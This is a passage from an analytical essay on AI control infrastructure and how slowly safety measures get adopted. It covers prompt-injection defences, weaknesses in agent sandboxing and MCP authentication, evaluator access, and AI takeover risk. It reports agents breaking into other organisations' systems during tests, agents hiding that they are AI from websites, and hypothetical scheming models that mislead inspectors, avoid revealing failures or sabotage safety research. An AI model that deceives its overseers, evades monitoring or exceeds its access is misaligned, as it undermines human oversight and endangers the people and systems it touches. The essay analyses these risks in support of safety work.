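| CaMeL | 93,700 | About 27% | 20 |
| DRIFT | 28,100 | 34.9% | 214 |
| IPIGuard | 60,500 | 35.7% | 435 |
| Progent | 63,400 | 40.6% | 676 |

Developers usually pay for AI models by the token, a piece of text the model processes. An undefended agent used 28,000 tokens per task, and CaMeL more than tripled the cost. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks. DRIFT, IPIGuard and Progent, which rely on a model to write some of their security rules, completed more tasks but let through more attacks. CapLite's developers made this comparison and had an interest in the result.

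How much a defence hinders an agent also depends on the model and the task. *AutoDojo* measured a loss of up to 7 percentage points for Progent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent with a weaker model, and the share of tasks completed fell from 56.3 to 28.5 percent in a simulated office and from 47.5 to 20.8 percent in a simulated chat service. Each task also needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

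Some designs may interfere less with agents' work. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a system that monitors an agent from inside the operating system and cuts off only the offending process or connection, so the agent can detect the failure and try something else. The system lowered the task completion rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points across four models.

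CaMeL's main users so far seem to be researchers who compare their own defences with it. A company could adopt it without coordinating with others and would be safer for it, but would have to write security policies, pay for more tokens and accept that its agent finished less work. Whether a company is right to refuse depends on how often real attacks succeed against ordinary agents, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

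### Agents without an operating system's protections

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need many of the protections that operating systems developed decades ago. It compares the model to an untrusted user and the software that runs the model's tools to the kernel. That software should enforce the rules even when somebody has manipulated the model.

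Researchers examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can add skills written by strangers, and three similar agents. None of the four kept tasks apart the way an operating system separates programs. Each tool's output went into the same context as everything else, where it could influence whatever the agent did next. The researchers then tried 16 attacks on each agent and recorded its star count on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

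| Agent | Main aim | First released | GitHub stars, May 2026 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad features | November 2025 | 366,200 | 16 |
| IronClaw | Security | February 2026 | 12,100 | 7 |
| Nanobot | Small, simple code | February 2026 | 41,300 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | Running OpenClaw inside a sandbox | March 2026 | 19,900 | 11 |

Some attacks did not apply to agents without the relevant feature, and the researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default. Stars are also more like bookmarks than a count of users.

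OpenClaw had a head start of more than two months, so its lead over IronClaw is weak evidence about what people want. Nanobot is a fairer comparison because its code appeared only one day before IronClaw's. It attracted more than three times as many stars. NemoClaw overtook IronClaw despite starting six weeks later. It comes from Nvidia, which must have helped, but it also lets people keep OpenClaw and its skills. KeyKOS similarly ran Unix so that people could keep their existing software. NemoClaw has much the same weakness as that arrangement, since its sandbox protects the computer around OpenClaw better than it protects one user or skill from another.

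*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks in five widely used agents, including Claude Code and Codex. It found a full equivalent for 11 and no equivalent at all for 65, and most of those 65 were protections. Many agents rely on written instructions telling the model what not to do. Such instructions meet none of the requirements that the 1972 Anderson Report set for a reference monitor, because the model can ignore them, an attacker can override them and nobody can verify them.

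Li and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions. Operating system developers added each protection in response to a particular threat, and they assume that any running program may be hostile. Agent developers treated the model as a cooperative component and added files, networking, memory and plug-ins within about three years. This fits Thaler and Aboba's account, in which a technology spreads before it attracts attackers, but agents spread much faster.

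### Authentication on Model Context Protocol servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to tools. For example, a company might run an MCP server that lets an agent search its customer database. Anthropic released the protocol in late 2024. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* notes that authentication was optional from the start and that security mechanisms arrived after the protocol was in wide use. Whoever runs a server still decides whether to require authentication.

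Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April and more than 21,000 a week later, though it had only just begun scanning and was still finding old ones. Several groups have tested whether such servers ask callers to identify themselves:

- In an early scan, Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 servers and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools for anyone who asked.
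- The security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorisation, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December.
- *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined about 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55 percent exposed their tools without authentication.
- *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers and found that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, the login standard that the protocol recommends.

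The last two results are compatible, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed password or key. But some of those keys were empty or easy to guess. *A First Measurement Study* tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one.

These surveys miss servers that run inside a company's network. Some open servers are probably harmless, such as those that search public documents, but others are plainly mistakes. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes unauthenticated servers at Fortune 500 companies that exposed employees' personal data.

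Low awareness and an insecure default are likely reasons for this. People often connect a server to try something out, it works without a login, and they get no reminder to add one. Coordination problems explain little of it, because an owner who requires a login is protected immediately, whatever other owners do, and the owner also suffers much of the damage from a break-in. Making authentication compulsory in the protocol would probably have caused little disruption in 2024, when there were few servers to break.

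*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, points out that an OAuth login can establish whether a user may use a server, but not whether a particular action fits the task. An agent connected to email, a database and a shell can use all three in response to a single malicious message. Semgrep proposes that servers issue short-lived capabilities for each task, such as permission to read one folder for five minutes. To ease adoption, servers would at first accept requests without these capabilities, but this would give little protection until they began to refuse such requests.

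### Agent identities, logs and disclosure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes shared systems that agents might need outside the model. These systems would link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, shape how agents interact, and detect and undo harm. For example, a website could use a visiting agent's identity to check whose agent it was and whether anyone had certified it. The paper compares this infrastructure with HTTPS, on which much of the internet now depends.

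An identity for AI agents that websites can check has a network effect, like a signature on an email. It may also have a penalty like the one in Ozment and Schechter's model, because a shop that turned away unidentified agents would lose customers.

Identities inside one company avoid this problem. Claude Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside its virtual machine and gives the agent a token with limited rights for each session. The company can cancel this token without affecting the user's own account. Matt Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a more ambitious version for Cloudflare, in which each task would get its own credential that expires when the task ends. If an agent read confidential data, the system would block it from contacting outsiders for the rest of that task. The design builds on existing OAuth standards, but it is a vendor's proposal and includes no usage figures.

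Useful logs have to record an agent's actions without relying on the agent's own account of them. Silverlock would collect these logs from the systems that approve each action. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied mostly kept ordinary text logs, which a malicious skill could overwrite. Overwriting them would make it hard to establish afterwards what the agent had done, or for whom.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, records what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Most agents also did not identify themselves as AI by default to the people and websites they dealt with. The Index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, so companies may do more testing than they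 report, but customers comparing agents could not have known about it.

Few developers have an obvious reason to identify their agents. Some websites block automated visitors, so an agent that looks like a person can finish more tasks, while the website is left not knowing who is visiting. This externality resembles the one behind Do Not Track, except that websites are now the ones harmed.

### Access for outside evaluators

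Anthropic is one of two companies that have started to let outsiders examine their work from the inside. In October 2026 it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

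OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The companies give up staff time and some secrecy under these arrangements, and neither has published an estimate of how much. The comparison with banks is also limited, because a bank cannot legally refuse an examiner, while METR and the others are there because the companies agreed to it. Anderson's warning about who pays an evaluator also applies, less strongly, to who grants the evaluator access.

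In November, METR estimated from internal data at Anthropic that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR was thus able to publish a criticism that Anthropic presumably did not welcome. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. OpenAI's arrangement is too new to judge by its results.

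### Whether the break-ins of summer 2026 changed demand

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI called its case a "warning shot". The Chatsworth collision helped create demand for train control. If a visible accident can do the same for AI control infrastructure, signs of that demand should have appeared by December.

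Products changed a lot in those months, but mostly in directions their makers had already chosen. Sandboxes for Claude Code and Cursor, OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode had all appeared by the end of April. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it explained the change at length, citing tired users, dangerous commands and faster work, but did not mention the break-ins. The incidents may still have hastened the decision. The timing makes a link to the incidents more plausible for the new evaluator access, which OpenAI and Anthropic both announced within a few months of them, although both companies had worked with outside evaluators for years.

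There is little evidence about purchasing decisions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises organisations to decide who can change an agent's permission mode and whether its sandbox is compulsory. It also warns that a company which only writes its standards into the agent's instructions has "documented an intention". This advice is sensible but does not show how many buyers follow it. Cursor and Anthropic both name large customers that use their safety features, though the customers Anthropic describes mostly wanted fewer interruptions. There seems to be no public count of companies that rejected an agent, or delayed buying one, because it lacked a particular control.

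Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. An exclusion leaves more of the loss with the company that uses the agent, which might make that company more careful. A discount for companies with sandboxes and reliable logs would create more direct demand for these tools, but insurers would need enough accident data to price it.

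The clearest change is in the courts, where California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that one of the break-ins was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, developers could bear more of the cost when their agents harm others, as railroads did after the Safety Appliance Act. But lawsuits did not persuade table saw makers to adopt a safer design. California's requirement that the largest AI developers report serious safety incidents was not a response to the summer's events, since it had been in force since January.

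Published figures on use are too sparse to settle the matter, and most either come from before July or describe a default that a company set for its customers. Researchers could learn more by repeating one of the MCP surveys with the same method, because thousands of owners each decide whether to protect their MCP servers, and nobody has switched authentication on for all of them.

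## Where the historical comparison holds for AI and where it breaks

If AI developers behave like the railroads and the saw makers, they will adopt control measures that cost them little and put off expensive ones until someone forces them to act. Adoption could be easier this time because only a few developers work at the frontier and their customers want reliable AI. But developers may also have much less time than the railroads had.

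### What competing developers will pay for

In nuclear power and aviation, companies commonly write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them when deciding whether to release a system, and that regulators use them to check compliance. A high-assurance safety case would have to show that the system is very unlikely to cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe.

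Ryan Greenblatt's *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025) gives leading companies less than a 20 percent chance of making such cases if, within four years, they build and use AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all intellectual work. He suggests limiting the risk of catastrophe that a company causes over its lifetime to 0.25 percent.

Greenblatt expects two obstacles to be especially hard. The company would have to stop the most capable governments from stealing its model, even if they made it a top priority. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, he might put the chance of scheming at around 3 percent, so other safeguards would have to cut the risk by a further factor of 12 or 13. He thinks there is perhaps a 40 percent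 chance that control measures could not achieve even a tenfold cut without making the company hopelessly uncompetitive.

Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add the equivalent of six years of research. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough that they might sabotage the research, so they would need safety cases of their own.

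The historical comparison bears on Greenblatt's other claim, that a company which couldn't make the case in time would go ahead anyway. A pause might have to last many years, which would end the company's position as a leading developer. Greenblatt adds that a company more careful than its rivals may be right to continue, since it can use its own AI to reduce the dangers that theirs create, but almost any company's leaders can believe that theirs is the more careful one. He doubts that companies would stop even if they thought they were imposing a 5 percent risk of catastrophe every year, though some might if they put the risk above 50 percent.

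This pressure is stronger than any in the railroad case. A railroad that fitted automatic couplers early wasted some money but kept its tracks and customers.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* collects several replies, including that a safety case gives researchers, engineers and policymakers a common document to work on, which could be useful even if its argument falls short. Greenblatt agrees that such benefits exist but expects them to be small, especially at less responsible companies. He would rather see work that could produce clear evidence of danger, because a test does little good if companies would ignore a bad result. The record of nuclear power and aviation doesn't resolve this disagreement, because regulators in those industries can refuse permission to operate, and a reactor doesn't try to mislead its inspectors as an AI system might.

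Some safety researchers think their field plans far too much for a world in which companies accept serious sacrifices and delays. Their explanation is that employees would make their company look reckless if they described how little delay it would tolerate, and outsiders worry that if they discuss less demanding measures, companies will feel free to stop there. They therefore think more people should work on protections that a hurried company could still put in place.

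That is good advice for most of the field, but some researchers should develop expensive AI safeguards before there is demand for them, so that the safeguards are ready when it comes. Railroads had already tested positive train control when the Chatsworth collision created the political will for it, so Congress could require it.

*Reshaping the AI Industry* considers a hypothetical safety method with a much smaller burden. The method solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what people intend, but it adds 10 percent to the computing power needed to train a model. According to the essay, some developers probably still wouldn't use it. Industry leaders might promise to adopt it once their models became dangerous, then misjudge when that happened.

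A 10 percent surcharge is small by the standards of the AI industry. If a developer's computing power quadrupled every year (an invented rate), the surcharge would set it back by about 25 days. CaMeL, the defence against prompt injection, adds far more than 10 percent to the cost of running an agent. But even a low cost may not be enough to get a safeguard adopted. Saw manufacturers turned down Gass's brake, which he expected to add only slightly more than 10 percent to the cost of a saw.

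The thought experiment also assumes that the method does nothing else for the developer. The essay points out that safety and usefulness often go together, since a model that behaves wildly in unfamiliar situations is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came out of alignment research, but developers adopted it widely because it made chatbots much better at following instructions. Engineers likewise had reasons besides security to choose Rust. So the 10 percent method would probably spread if customers could notice the improvement. If it prevented only a disaster that had never happened, it would fare more like the saw brake.

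### A handful of developers

DNSSEC needed millions of domain owners to act, whereas *Reshaping the AI Industry* observes that a few companies and governments control most of the world's computing power. Agreement is easier with fewer parties. If each of 20 developers independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a measure, the chance that all 20 would accept it would be about 12 percent. With five developers, it would be about 59 percent. Each developer can also act as a gatekeeper for its own customers, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

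This is an advantage over most of the historical cases, but it has limits. Browser makers could be strict about HTTPS partly because website owners did most of the work of switching. A frontier developer that slowed its own research for safety would bear the delay itself. A small group can also agree to do nothing, which is what SawStop accused the saw manufacturers of.

A single holdout also matters more with AI. A website without HTTPS mainly endangers its own visitors, but a developer that lost control of a very powerful model could endanger everyone. The group also stays small only if its members can prevent theft of their models, and Greenblatt doubts they can keep out the most capable governments.

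### Customers who want reliable AI

The most hopeful argument against the comparison is that customers will demand well-controlled AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that market forces will do much to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

They argue that safety concerns already slow the use of AI wherever mistakes are serious. The two computer scientists had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check, as hospitals discovered with a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool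 looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" cases doctors had already found.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety helping a company commercially is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and shut down. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety partly explains each outcome.

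But a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the case is also evidence for mandates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, competed by cutting safety when other people bore the harm. They want regulation to prevent this. Their examples of caution come mostly from hospitals, courts and roads. By contrast, nobody needs a licence to install a coding agent, and many users have switched off its permission checks.

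There is also a difference between the failures that buyers notice and the ones that worry Greenblatt. Take a company worth $50 million that uses AI agents, with invented figures:

| | Everyday mistakes | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | Certain | 1 in 100,000 |
| Total harm | $200,000 | $100 billion |
| Expected harm to everyone, per year | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Expected loss to the company, per year | $200,000 | $500 |

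The catastrophe does five times as much expected harm as the everyday mistakes, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so it would pay up to $200,000 a year to prevent the mistakes and only $500 to prevent the catastrophe. Making the company liable for the full $100 billion would change little, because it could never pay that much.

Some controls, such as a sandbox that stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder, also limit an agent that is trying to do harm. However, customers have no reason to demand a sandbox that could hold a model much more skilled than the people who built it, or an automatic reviewer that could catch a model hiding its intentions. The market for secure operating systems divided in much the same way, between C2 products and high-assurance kernels. A scheming model would make the lack of demand worse, because it would do its ordinary work well and give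 customers no reason to complain.

### Decades of adoption and a three-year warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that one person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down.

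In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within that year if there was no slowdown.

These are one expert's judgments, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. But slow adoption is a problem even for someone who thinks Christiano is far too pessimistic. The table shows how likely a takeover would be before a new safeguard had spread, if the safeguard took as long as earlier technologies did. The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, which is a simplification and not something Christiano claims.

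| Technology | Period | Time | Takeover comes first, at 50% risk per three years | At 5% risk per three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Preview to default, 2026 | Under 5 months | 9% | Under 1% |
| SSH | Release to two million users, 1995–2000 | 5.5 years | 72% | 9% |
| HTTPS | Introduction to about 80% of page loads, 1994–2020 | 26 years | Over 99% | 36% |
| Automatic couplers | Janney's patent to the final deadline, 1873–1900 | 27 years | Over 99% | 37% |
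| Positive train control | First recommendation to full operation, 1970–2020 | 50 years | Over 99% | 57% |

Auto mode shows how quickly a developer can spread a safeguard that it wants its customers to have. But auto mode also made the product more convenient, so it is weak evidence of how quickly developers would adopt a safeguard that slowed them down.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive much more slowly. They point out that factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people working with AI. If they are right, AI would be far easier to control.

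The main question is where the danger would arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risk comes mainly from deploying AI, and that deployment is slow. Christiano worries about what happens inside AI developers, where AI could help build better AI before most customers have changed how they work. In that case, slow adoption by offices and hospitals would offer little protection. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes Christiano's concern more plausible, but it doesn't show that developers will lose control.

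### Waiting for a disaster

Disasters have often prompted safety laws, but an AI accident could create the missing demand only if people survived it with the power to respond. Congress was still able to pass a law after the Chatsworth collision. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he warned that rapid progress might lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). Nobody would be able to impose a mandate after a disaster like that.

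People who are less worried reply that weaker systems should fail in less harmful ways before stronger ones exist, and that regulators can learn from those failures. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within the day. Automated trading probably played a part, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

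The reply is partly right, since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 without causing a catastrophe. Christiano also sees warnings, and told his audience that the past few months had brought roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad. The disagreement is over whether people will respond in time.

Early warning signs from AI may not lead to adequate action. Greenblatt thinks that clear evidence of a misaligned model could win a lot of support for action, but doubts that the action would be fast and strong enough. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect early problems. People may also take a near miss as proof that their safeguards work. And a model capable of scheming would have good reason to avoid small failures that might give it away.

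Even a quick response may come too late. Railroads needed 12 years to get positive train control working everywhere the law required it. The delay would be shorter for AI because installing software is much faster than equipping locomotives, but only if a suitable safeguard already existed.

### Machine-written proofs

AI is also making some safety measures cheaper, which could weaken one of the best reasons for refusing them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. It used to take rare experts a great deal of time. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. As of 2009, proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years. Kleppmann says that for most software, bugs were expected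 to cost less than verification.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It proceeded roughly as follows:

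1. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes.
2. The team turned 239 of these tests into general statements. A test can show that a program survived the inputs someone tried, while the new statements said that it would finish normally on *every* input under 64 megabytes.
3. Claude wrote the proofs, and in some cases first fixed bugs that made the statement false.
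4. Rocq, a program for checking proofs, verified each one. If Claude made a mistake in a proof, Rocq would reject it, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

The comparison with seL4 is inexact because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, whereas Claude proved that certain programs don't crash or misuse memory. Claude's proofs also cover only the tested entry points and depend on a simplified model of Linux and of one type of processor. Still, nobody would have paid experts to write such proofs by hand for 123 libraries.

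The benefits of verification are also rising, because attackers can use AI to find and exploit bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, concludes that AI has already made formal verification mainstream. The trading firm Jane Street, which had long thought formal methods weren't worth the cost, is now advertising for engineers who specialise in them.

Easier proofs could help AI control infrastructure in particular. Designers of high-assurance kernels left out useful features to keep the code small enough for people to analyse. If machines can write the proofs, a sandbox or permission system might be larger and still trustworthy. AI might also reduce the cost of rewriting applications for capability systems, which Shapiro called a multi-billion dollar problem, though no one has yet shown this on a large scale.

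Somebody still has to choose what to prove. Even if Tymshare's compiler had been proved never to crash, a customer could still have used it to overwrite the billing records. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part. Keles adds that people have to check the definitions and the model of the machine, since a mistake in either can make a valid proof worthless. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by 1,000, far more than the few specialists who used to examine such claims could review. For a large AI model, the problem is more basic, because nobody knows how to write "does not scheme" as a precise mathematical property.

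Making assurance easier to produce does not make people act on it either. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and report 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12 percent. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling the company. But maintainers, often volunteers, still had to find time to check each report and repair the code, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports the company's view that they had become a major bottleneck.
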